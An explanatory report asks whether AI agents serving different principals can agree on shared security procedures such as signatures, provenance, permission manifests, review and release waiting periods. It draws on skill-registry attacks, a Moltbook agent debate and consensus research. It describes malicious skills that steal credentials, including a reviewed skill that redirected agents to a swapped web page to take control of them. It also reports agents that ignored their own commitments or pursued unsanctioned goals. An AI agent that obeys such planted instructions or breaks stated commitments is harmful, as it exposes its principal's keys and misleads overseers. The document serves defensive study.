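# Can AI agents with different interests agree on shared security procedures?

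## What would the agents be agreeing on?

An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a language model, that takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It edits files, runs commands, sends messages and installs more software when a task requires it. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) describes an agent as a system made up of one or more language models, typically with memory, tools and some autonomy, that works towards goals. This description is useful for security because it draws attention to where each part comes from.

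Agents that work for different companies often get their software components from the same public stores. If one store carries something harmful, any of them may install it. So it seems natural for agents to agree on a protocol, a security procedure that several of them follow, such as reviewing every release before installing it. Agents have already argued about this in public on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Whether they can agree depends a good deal on what the procedure contains, how many resources it uses and whom it slows down.

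### How software reaches an agent

Nearly all developers build their programs partly from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. A package that a project needs is called a dependency. Public registries store these packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The software supply chain is everyone and everything that a piece of software passes through between its author and the machine that runs it.

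A developer can ask a coding agent for a feature in ordinary language without naming a library. If the agent decides that it needs one, for example for matrix arithmetic, it writes the library's name and often a version number into a file that lists the project's dependencies. A package manager then fetches the code from the registry. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents sixty tasks whose prompts never named a dependency, and in most runs the agents picked one anyway.

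At other times agents follow a project's setup instructions when choosing what to install. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) found that coding agents install what those instructions list without verifying names, sources or known vulnerabilities. A package can run code during installation, so a check afterwards may come too late. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes by agents and humans, and found that agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46 percent of cases. That rate is modest, but agents make such choices all day, and the figure excludes harmful code that nobody has recognised yet.

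Skills are a newer kind of dependency. A skill is a folder that gives an agent a new ability. It contains a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and often scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). At startup, the agent loads the name and description of every skill. When a request seems to fit one, the agent reads the full instructions. If those call for a script, the agent runs it and sees only the output.

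Installing a skill takes one command. ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, a widely used agent program. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation, an agent picks up a newly installed skill in its next session. OpenClaw also accepts skills from a code repository or a local folder. These skills never pass through the registry, and the update command skips them.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) treats installing a skill as a standing authorisation because, unlike a prompt, which directs the agent once, a skill continues to direct it. The skill also works with whatever the agent already has, which *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) lists as the command line, files, network connection and credentials.

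### How malicious code gets in

The simplest attack is typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes something under a name close to a popular one and waits for a user or an agent to choose it by mistake. Language models also sometimes invent plausible package names, which an attacker can then register. In early 2026, security researchers traced at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve publisher accounts. Publishing there requires a GitHub account at least one week old.

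Taking over a trusted account is harder but reaches more users. In September 2025 an attacker phished an npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. The community caught them after about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes other attackers who published clean look-alike skills on another registry, skills.sh, and added malicious instructions only after the install counts had grown. One family of these skills passed 1.7 million installs, though that figure counts downloads rather than distinct victims. Li and colleagues report that the hosting platforms removed the offending entries within twelve hours of hearing about them, but that the copies on users' machines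 remained. A skill is a folder, and the format has no way to recall copies that users have already downloaded.

In a June 2026 demonstration, researchers at Air Security published a skill whose instructions sent agents to a web page the researchers controlled. After the skill passed review, they changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner had cleared the skill, since the harmful content was only on the web page.

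Agents have reason to agree on these procedures because a careless agent can harm people other than its own principal. The skills.sh thieves collected, among other things, the tokens developers use to publish packages, and anyone who holds such a token can push a malicious update to everyone who relies on the victim's work. Careless installs also raise download counts, which users and automated installers take as a sign of quality. Li and colleagues also consider a route in which a compromised agent passes harmful instructions to other agents in its messages, but they found no documented case of it involving skills, so the argument for a common procedure rests for now on stolen tokens and inflated download counts.

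### What the usual protections do

A digital signature is a code that a publisher computes from a file and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and that someone with the private key signed it. A valid signature doesn't show that the file is safe, and anyone who steals the private key can produce one. Li and colleagues argue that if marketplaces accepted only skills signed by verified publishers, typosquatting would stop and account takeovers would become harder. They found no marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity.

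Provenance is a checkable record of who wrote, built and reviewed a piece of software, so it covers earlier steps than a signature does. An agent can use it to refuse, for instance, software that only its author has reviewed. Nichols and colleagues want a "bill of materials" for agents, a parts list that would cover both provenance and permissions. Signing the skill's own files or recording their provenance would not have helped against the Air Security demonstration, because those files never changed.

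A permission manifest lists the only files, network addresses and other resources that a piece of software may access. It helps only if some program enforces it. The skill format has an optional field for listing the tools a skill may use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies this field, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it, so the same skill can be restricted in one and unrestricted in the other. Manifests also take work to write. *SkillGuard* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing them, reports that reference manifests for a set of safe skills needed an average of 7.4 permissions per skill. A protocol that required manifests would create the most work for whoever publishes the most skills.

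Independent review means that someone other than the author examines a release before others install it. Automated scanners do this cheaply but not well enough. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, Trail of Bits reports that it got malicious skills past the scanners on both ClawHub and skills.sh, and it recommends collections in which people control what is added. This takes skilled people's time, which somebody has to pay for.

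The last protection is to wait before adopting new releases. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now holds back ordinary new releases for at least three days, because the community usually catches malicious versions of popular packages within hours. GitHub bases this on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and says a delay could have filtered out most of them. It concedes that a delay does little against a backdoor that lies dormant for months. Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that offer such a setting, from pnpm in September 2025 to npm in February 2026.

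Waiting also carries a security risk, since new releases contain fixes. Dependabot exempts security updates for that reason, but not every security fix is labeled as one. Sharma and colleagues see delays as part of the problem, and their tool, YUL, blocks a coding agent from declaring any version except the latest release. On the day a release comes out, no agent can follow both YUL and a three-day wait, though both are reasonable security procedures. Waiting also depends on someone finding the problems in the meantime. Scanners and researchers find many of them, but presumably some are discovered by people who installed early and were harmed, in which case those who wait benefit from other people's early installs.

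### Settling, joining and following

"Agreement" can mean three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Agents *settle the text* of a protocol when they arrive at one wording, for example one that requires a seven-day wait before using a new release and splits the reviewers' fees equally. An agent *joins* when it, or its principal, accepts that text as binding and takes on its share of the cost. It *follows* the protocol when it actually waits, even when a deadline is close and yesterday's release would solve the problem.

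One of these can easily exist without the others. Agents can agree on a text that no principal will pay for. A member can pay its fees but skip the seven-day wait, and an outsider can observe the wait without joining. Approving replies in a discussion thread are evidence of little beyond agreement on the text.

Agents that run on language models may also join a procedure without following it because giving a model a rule doesn't ensure that the model obeys it. In one run, Sharma and colleagues saw a coding agent look up the newest release of a database connector and then pick a far older one "for predictability". The agent wasn't disobeying, since it had no instruction in that run to use the newest version, but it had the relevant fact and set it aside. For this reason, their tool runs as a separate check outside the model instead of relying on a prompt.

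### Where an agent's interest comes from

Calling an agent self-interested need not imply anything about its inner life. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) requires only that an agent can pursue its own interests, or its user's, even when these conflict with other agents or with the system around it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) likewise allows for both an agent's own objectives and those delegated by a principal. For this report's question, it helps to separate three sources of an agent's interests.

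An agent's position could reflect its principal's interest. A bank loses a great deal if someone steals its credentials, so an agent that serves the bank well will favour strict rules. The agent's position could also reflect the objective it was given, which may differ from that interest. If the bank's engineers told the agent to close as many tickets as possible, it may press for a short waiting period that the bank, on reflection, would not want.

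Agents also have habits from training that nobody asked for. Sharma and colleagues report a possible example, though they present it as a defect, not a motive. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an out-of-date version in 29 percent of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39 percent, often because the model used a version it remembered from training. An observer who saw only these choices might conclude that the agents favour a long waiting period.

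Most of the theory requires only that agents act *as if* they preferred some outcomes to others, consistently enough that a single ranking fits their choices. It doesn't need to specify what produces that ranking, but the source matters for remedies. A principal can rewrite an objective in a minute but can't rewrite a habit from training, and a discount on the principal's fees may not influence an agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on fees.

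### Five agents and one registry

Three terms from economics come up repeatedly. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into a collective decision and, sometimes, payments. Majority votes and auctions are both mechanisms. The designer of a mechanism has to expect participants to report whatever serves them, whether or not it is true.

An *equilibrium* is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium. The word implies only stability, so a group can be stuck in an equilibrium that all its members dislike.

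A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude people who haven't contributed. Review of a shared registry comes close to being one. Once a reviewer has exposed a malicious release and the registry has removed it, every user is safer, including those who contributed nothing. This gives each user a reason to leave the work to others.

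The rest of the argument uses an invented example in which five agents, A to E, have different principals and install software from the same registry. They could hire an independent reviewer to examine all releases for 100 units a month, or 20 each if they split the bill equally. The review protects all five, whoever pays, but they don't value it equally. A may act for a company with a lot to lose, while E may run on a test machine that its owner wipes every night.

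The agents also want a waiting period before new releases become available. The registry can apply only one period to everyone, and each agent likes a period less the more it exceeds or falls short of the agent's preferred length.

| Agent | Monthly value of the review | Equal share of the cost | Preferred waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 20 | 14 days |
| B | 38 | 20 | 7 days |
| C | 25 | 20 | 3 days |
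| D | 5 | 20 | 2 days |
| E | 0 | 20 | 0 days |

These numbers are the agents' true values and preferences. An agent doesn't have to reveal its row to the others, or report it honestly when they ask.

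## What happened when AI agents debated a supply-chain threat?

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-style discussion site with communities, comment threads and votes, where only AI agents may post. Most of its members run on OpenClaw. An agent joins by installing a skill that tells it to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every few hours (every 30 minutes from 5 February) and follow them. On each visit, the agent reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next visit. A human owner must confirm the account by email and with a post on X.

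Moltbook reached its members through a skill and also encouraged them to install other skills with one command. On 30 January, one member publicly argued that this was dangerous.

### The warning

The member was an agent named eudaemon_0, and its post was titled "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary". A binary is a compiled program, so the title likens a skill's plain-language instructions to a program from an unknown author. The evidence came from another agent, Rufio, which had scanned all 286 skills on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub, with YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns typical of malware. One skill posed as a weather service, copied the file where agents kept their access keys and sent the contents to an outside website.

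*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu et al., 2026) reproduces the four measures the post asked for. Authors would sign their skills, and Moltbook would verify their identities. Every skill would carry an "isnad chain" recording who wrote, audited and vouched for it. Each skill would include a manifest listing its permissions. Agents would run their own YARA scans and publish the results.

The isnad comes from Islamic scholarship, where it is the list of people who passed on a hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Scholars judge the report partly by whether those people were reliable. An isnad chain for a skill similarly records where the skill came from and names those who vouch for it, so its value depends on who they are.

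*Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (Specter, 2026), a news item from the same day, reports that Moltbook had 1,261 registered agents. According to eudaemon_0's estimate, if a tenth of them installed a popular-looking malicious skill, it would compromise 126. The post ended by asking who would help build a security layer.

This was conventional security advice. *SoK* (2026), a research survey of agent skills, also recommends signatures and audits, as well as monitoring skills while they run and keeping agents on a fixed version of each skill. npm introduced package signing in 2022. Such measures presumably appear many times in language models' training data, so several agents could propose them without having persuaded one another.

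The scan also missed most of the danger, or ran too early to detect it. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* lists four other malicious skills that appeared between 27 and 29 January. They contained hundreds of lines of plausible documentation about cryptocurrency trading, including an instruction to download an extra tool first. A search for known malicious code could easily miss that instruction. Trail of Bits later found that even a simple disguise reliably defeats pattern-matching scanners, which suggests that the community's YARA scans would have offered limited protection.

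The post became very popular, though some of the figures are doubtful. Specter counted more than 350 upvotes on the first day. BornAgainBeardy (2026), in *Moltbook Weekly*, an agent's blog about the site, reported 4,016 upvotes and over 106,000 comments by about 10 February. Live in the Future's *335 Poisoned Skills, 300,000 Exposed Agents* later gave 7,909 upvotes and called this the site's highest score. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for that figure, since it found a top score of 7,858 among posts collected up to 9 March, though it did not name the post.

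The comment count has no such support, and BornAgainBeardy itself marked it as suspicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues could retrieve only 25,786 of the 99,463 comments listed for a different post. Part of that gap may come from the site's interface, which doesn't return deep threads in full.

### What the replies proposed, and who would have gained

Agents that accepted the warning still disagreed about what to build first. BornAgainBeardy, a Moltbook agent that started its blog at its owner's request, sorted the replies into camps, though this is one participant's reading of a huge thread.

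One camp wanted to use the ERC-8004 standard to record agents' identities on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. An agent in this camp argued that 847 successful transactions in six months without a dispute are better evidence than three agents vouching for someone. This approach would favour agents that already trade on a blockchain and whoever runs the identity registry. Careful newcomers would look untrustworthy because they had no history. It's also unclear how well a payment record predicts whether an agent's code is safe, since the skills.sh thieves had a clean record at first.

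Someone was already competing to be the registry. *Malicious AI Agent Skills Exposed* (2026), an automated scan report, lists a skill that connects agents to a self-described "official" identity registry on a blockchain, and gives it a risk rating of 91 percent. The rating may well be wrong, but the skill had 5,687 downloads.

Another camp wanted to start with a few trusted auditors and let reputation spread from them. It proposed eudaemon_0, Rufio and a third agent, Mark_Crystal. That would have made eudaemon_0 a gatekeeper for the problem it had raised. Rufio and eudaemon_0 were obvious candidates, because Rufio had run the scan and eudaemon_0 had publicised it. BornAgainBeardy doesn't record who nominated whom, and the episode doesn't prove that eudaemon_0 wanted the role. The role would still have given it an advantage, because later auditors would have needed the first auditors' approval.

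Moltbook's official account was among those who wanted permission manifests to come first. A manifest would show when a skill that claims to format text also requests access to stored keys, so nobody would have to trust an auditor to notice the mismatch. Publishers and the makers of agent programs would have done most of the work, leaving very little for Moltbook. Moltbook had more to gain from the proposal in the original post, which would have made the site the place where authors prove their identity.

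An agent named bicep suggested a prediction market in which agents who had read a skill's code would bet on whether it was malicious. The market price would serve as a public estimate of the risk. This market would reward agents that can read code and have money to stake, but it would also reward the attacker, who knows the skill is malicious and can bet on it before anyone else finds out.

These schemes are compatible, since a registry could require manifests and publish auditors' names on the same page. But the order matters to those involved, because whichever system comes first gets the users and the reputation. BornAgainBeardy described the community as split and wondered whether anyone would build the manifests. Its summary of the schemes also leaves open who would pay the auditors. The agents broadly agreed on the problem but never settled the text of a protocol, so their principals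 had nothing to join.

### What people built afterwards

Some of the thread's vocabulary later appeared in software. skills.sh's *Security Skill Scanner* describes a skill that searches other skills for suspicious patterns, watches Moltbook for scam alerts and keeps permission manifests "with Isnad chains". ClawHub's *Moltbook Signed Posts* is a skill that lets an agent sign its Moltbook posts. That helps against impersonation, but it wouldn't have stopped the weather skill, because it signs only posts, not skills. Both are optional tools that one user can install without asking anyone else.

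The registries' operators took the measures that applied to everyone. ClawHub had an automated scanner by 18 February, when a scan record on ClawHub (2026) marked a skill for posting on Moltbook as suspicious because its scripts read stored credentials and tried to contact an internal server that wasn't in its instructions. A language model, gpt-5-mini, wrote the verdict. Live in the Future states that in March ClawHub's publishing process still had no automated scanning, signatures or manifests. The scan record contradicts the claim about scanning, unless the article's claim is only that the scanner didn't hold up publication.

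That spring, according to *MalSkills* (2026), ClawHub combined its own moderation system with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and skills.sh used scanners from three outside suppliers. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that some registries also use scan results to make suspicious skills harder to find.

The operators were most likely responding to the attacks, perhaps with some extra pressure from the debate on Moltbook. In early February the security company Repello AI found 335 malicious skills on ClawHub that it traced to a single campaign, and another company, Snyk, found critical flaws in 13.4 percent of the 3,984 skills it audited. The debate could have influenced the operators, since eudaemon_0's post came almost three weeks before the scan record, but no known statement from either registry credits the thread. The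 operators also ran scanners centrally, with help from security companies, whereas eudaemon_0 had asked for agents to do the scanning and vouch for one another. A registry can scan its own listings without anybody's agreement, which may be why scanning came first.

It was only a partial remedy. *MalSkills* tested a new detection tool on 150,108 skills from seven registries. The tool flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious, including 262 in the three registries that claimed to run security checks. The confirmed cases are a small share of all the skills, but they include only what one tool caught.

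Measures that needed wider cooperation made less progress. According to *skills registry threat models* (June 2026), skills still ran with the agent's own permissions. The file that lists an agent's installed skills recorded their names but not their contents, so an agent couldn't use it to detect that a skill had changed under the same name.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (May 2026) describes a design that is closer to an isnad chain. A developer submits a skill to a registry, which passes it to a pool of auditors. Each auditor independently examines the skill and returns a signed verdict of safe, unsafe or abstain, with a list of findings and a confidence score. Every verdict refers to a fixed version of the skill. Because the auditors work independently, this is stronger than a chain of vouching, in which people or agents later in the chain may trust the earlier ones without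 checking.

### How much of it was a debate

The corpus that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected gives reasons to doubt that a thread with thousands of upvotes reflects deliberation. It covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. Because 97.3 percent of the comments never received an upvote, votes did almost nothing to separate good replies from bad ones. The researchers also used a trained classifier to label how each comment relates to the post or comment before it. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6 percent of cases, support in 34 percent, and disagreement in 0.01 percent. Most authors (91.4 percent) never commented in their own threads.

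Bargaining over a protocol requires someone to reject a proposal and offer a different version. By these figures, that hardly ever happened on Moltbook. But the figures are averages for the whole site, and the security thread may have been an exception. The classifier also learned from human debates, so it may miss a rival proposal phrased as support, such as "great idea, and we should start with manifests."

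The lack of upvotes on comments probably reflects the agents' instructions more than their judgement. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that upvoting became an explicit step in Moltbook's checklist only around 1 March. Dube and colleagues quote instructions to "upvote generously", so the two groups may have read different versions of the instruction file. Either way, upvotes are a poor measure of how many agents would have accepted the proposals.

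Zerhoudi and colleagues then used archived copies of the instruction files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. These four had the clearest results:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on what new agents may do in their first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the largest community | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83 percent |
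| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post appears, and looser rules on following others | Daily posts rose by 160 percent, and the share of spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 percent |
| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, don't post out of habit, upvote what you enjoy | Daily posts fell by 48 percent, while authors took part in about 13 percent of their own threads, as before |

The paper concludes that hard constraints work, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step. The limits on new agents support this well, but the other results support it less clearly. The cryptocurrency ban and the advice against posting out of habit were both sentences in a text file, yet posting changed sharply after each. The instruction to answer replies first was in the same March file and had top priority, but it had no visible effect in the four days the data cover. There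 was also no comparison group, and the site was changing quickly for other reasons.

Even so, the pattern matters for a security protocol, because a resolution that agents approve in a thread is at best guidance they can ignore. If a registry withholds new releases for three days, even agents that never read the thread have to wait.

Dube and colleagues offer a reason why the thread might have had little effect. They inspected the software behind one typical Moltbook agent to see what text its language model receives before it writes a comment. That text contained about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) before any post was added, including a description of the agent's personality, a list of its tools and Moltbook's instructions. A typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8 percent of the total. What the agent reads in the feed also disappears after the visit unless the agent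 saves it in a memory file.

If that holds for most members, an agent could endorse isnad chains and, hours later, install an unaudited skill with no record of its endorsement. The inspection covered only one agent, and others may save more. But a protocol that exists only in a comment thread would influence few of the installation decisions it is meant to govern.

The same study classifies 47.9 percent of comments as low in substance and could not assign a topic to another 14.4 percent. It takes the isnad comparison more seriously, attributing it to knowledge from training that the agent's circumstances brought out, because nothing in the files that define an agent's identity mentions hadith. An agent on Moltbook can evidently produce an original proposal, but there is much less evidence that the other agents absorbed it.

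### Who was talking

A person may have written or prompted any of these posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to distinguish human influence from autonomous activity by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, while a human can prompt it at any moment. The study divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and treats a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting. According to Dube and colleagues, the study found signs of human influence in 54.8 percent of agents, and found that four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments.

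Scripts that send posts in batches may also produce irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents posted irregularly, but about a quarter of the gaps between their actions were shorter than a second. No human types that fast, and the researchers attribute the pattern to such scripts. So the 54.8 percent figure is not the share of agents whose posts a human wrote.

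It is not known whether eudaemon_0's owner suggested the topic, wrote the text or knew nothing about it. This uncertainty weakens the case as evidence that agents will notice a common threat and organise against it on their own. It matters less for whether agents with different principals can agree, because in practice principals would instruct their agents before any negotiation that affected them.

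### Two agents that adopted a stricter rule

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that documents an agreement in much more detail. The humans involved are known, and there are full conversation logs. Several OpenClaw agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty researchers tested the agents and often tried to mislead them. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same owner.

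One researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later the owner reminded both agents to check and answer their email, and they posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was using the same sequence on both of them, starting with ordinary research conversation and then making requests about their files. Mira replied that it had grown too comfortable and promised to refuse such requests from the researcher in future.

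Nobody had told the agents to confer or adopt a rule, so in that sense their agreement was unprompted. But a human reminder started the exchange, and Mira asked the owner how cautious it should be. The larger limitation is that the two agents had nothing to bargain over, since they served the same principal and neither lost anything by refusing a stranger's requests. In the example of the five agents and one registry, this would be like giving every agent the same row in the table.

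The same pair also showed how agreement can reinforce a mistake. A researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. The agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging the chat account to ask whether its user was really the owner, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's verdict as confirmation, although both verdicts depended on the same account. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that agents tested in 2026 also developed shared conventions while pursuing goals their developers had not sanctioned, so agreement alone doesn't show that agents have a good purpose.

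Shapira and colleagues report Mira's promise but no later test of whether Mira kept it. Another agent in the study, Ash, which ran on a different model, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who wrote to it.

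## Can language-model agents reach agreement when nothing is at stake?

The Moltbook thread never produced an agreed text, perhaps because its members wanted different things or perhaps because language-model agents are bad at settling on one proposal. Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving agents a question whose answer none of them cares about. If the agents still fail, a conflict of interest can't be the reason.

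Faulty or hostile participants can also prevent an agreement. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including by lying. An example would be an agent that an attacker has taken over through a malicious skill.

### How many liars a group can tolerate

The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. They need to act together, but some are traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. A solution has to ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the one he sent.

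With three generals, a single traitor makes agreement impossible to guarantee. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if Lieutenant 2 really did receive "retreat", he has to retreat for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

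A fourth general makes the problem solvable. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, the other two still have two true versions each, so they follow the real order. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

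In general, N participants can guarantee agreement despite B Byzantine ones only if N is at least 3B + 1. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could each play the part of a third of that group and reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible. So the five agents that share a registry can tolerate one Byzantine member, but tolerating two would require seven agents. Lamport and colleagues prove that the bound is the same even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

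Signed messages remove this bound, because it depends on a lieutenant being able to misreport his order. If nobody can forge a signature, Lieutenant 2 can't claim he was told to retreat without showing a "retreat" order signed by the commander, and a commander who signed both orders reveals himself as a traitor. Loyal generals can then agree on an order however many traitors there are. Recipients must be able to prove to others who sent a message, not just know it themselves, which the digital signatures used for software packages would allow. Signatures don't stop a traitor from voting for a bad plan, though, so a majority vote still needs more honest voters than dishonest ones.

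### Stalling and settling badly

A group can fail by never reaching a decision, which is a loss of *liveness*, or by settling on a bad value, which is a loss of *validity*. For example, agents negotiating a waiting period all carry on as before if they stall, but if they settle on a bad value, they may adopt a period of zero days that only an attacker proposed.

The bound describes what a suitable algorithm can achieve, but a group of prompted language models may do much worse. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a game in which each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer it to any other. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposal and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result.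 A result is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

In 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6 percent ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent for groups of 4 agents to 33.3 percent for groups of 16.

A simple program would win this game every time, for instance by having each agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round. The prompt contained no such rule. Its instruction to look at what most agents were proposing helps little when nearly every agent starts with a different number. So the agents may have been willing to give way but had no shared method for deciding who should.

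In some runs, the agents read a warning that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1 percent of runs with this warning and in 75.4 percent without it, and the warned groups took about twice as long. The comparison probably overstates the harm done by the warning, because the agents in the other runs read that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another. Still, agents negotiating a security protocol can hardly avoid discussing attackers, so their situation is closer to that of the warned groups.

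Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Even one made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number. The Byzantine agents were weaker than the traitors in the generals' story because they had to send the same message to everyone.

The instructions may have made matters worse because they were inconsistent. One part of the warned agents' prompt required all agents to propose the same value to win, while another required this only of the honest agents. An agent that took the first part literally would keep waiting for a saboteur to agree.

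### Do stronger models do better?

These results come from two small models from one family, facing one type of saboteur, with 25 runs for each number of saboteurs. Stronger models do better, at least without saboteurs. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on either 0 or 1. Each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 67 percent of cases. Agreeing on one of two options is easier than agreeing on one of 51, but even the successful models are now well over a year old.

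Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 85 percent of these small cases, but its success across all the benchmark's tasks fell to nearly zero with 100 agents. In the transcripts, some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, even when it was wrong.

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) model why group size matters. An agent reads everyone's opinion on two options and then picks one. Let m be the first option's lead as a share of the group, so that a split of 52 to 48 gives m = 0.04. The agent picks the first option with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where β measures how strongly it responds to the lead. The new lead is then tanh(βm) on average, which is close to βm when m is small. If β is 1.5, a lead of 0.04 grows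 to about 0.06 and keeps growing. If β is 0.8, it falls to about 0.03 and continues to shrink toward zero. Consensus therefore requires β to be above 1.

They found that β falls as the group grows, so each model has a group size beyond which agreement becomes practically impossible. That size rises exponentially with the model's language ability, and for the most advanced models they tested, it exceeded that of a typical informal human group. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the measurement and attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognise a strong majority at any group size but fail to notice a narrow lead in a long list of opinions. If this is right, a registry could remove much of the difficulty by counting the opinions and publishing the totals.

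The newest test includes a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though its agents do have something at stake. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, put 36 agents in a network and gave them up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half would earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half the reverse. Without unanimity, nobody earned anything. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached consensus in 129 of 180 games, and the results depended heavily on who was connected to whom:

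| Network | Agents can message neighbours | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 30 of 30 games | 28 of 30 |
| "Small world", with short paths between most agents | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Nine tight groups of four, each linked to the next | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

GPT-5.6 Sol agents readily switched to the colour most of their neighbours had chosen, and they used messages to pass on news about more distant agents. In the tight groups, following their neighbours probably made it harder for all the agents to agree. Once a group of four has settled on red, each member sees mostly red around it and has little reason to change, even if the next group is blue.

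Six older open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, nearly always when messages went to the whole network or when one colour started with a large majority. Model size didn't explain the differences between them. When every message went to everyone, Qwen 2.5 3B reached consensus in all 30 games and Qwen 2.5 72B in none. Among Mistral Large and GPT-5.6 Sol agents, agreement was less common when agents sent more private messages. This is some reason for agents to negotiate a protocol in one open channel.

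GPT-5.6 Sol's success suggests that the poor results in the number game do not reflect a general limit of language-model agents. But the stakes were low, since an agent that gave way still earned three quarters of what it could have earned. Jones and colleagues also included no saboteurs, so agents running on a frontier model might still fail to agree when one joins.

### Discarding the extremes

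Another way to improve agreement is to filter the proposals that the same weak models see. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a filter from classical consensus theory. In each round, a short program sorts the proposals and removes the B highest and the B lowest before an agent's language model sees them.

Suppose seven agents propose waiting periods and two of them are Byzantine. The honest proposals are 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 days, and the Byzantine ones are 0 and 50. The average of all seven is above 10 days, more than any honest agent asked for. The program sorts the proposals and removes the two lowest (0 and 3) and the two highest (6 and 50), which leaves 4, 5 and 5.

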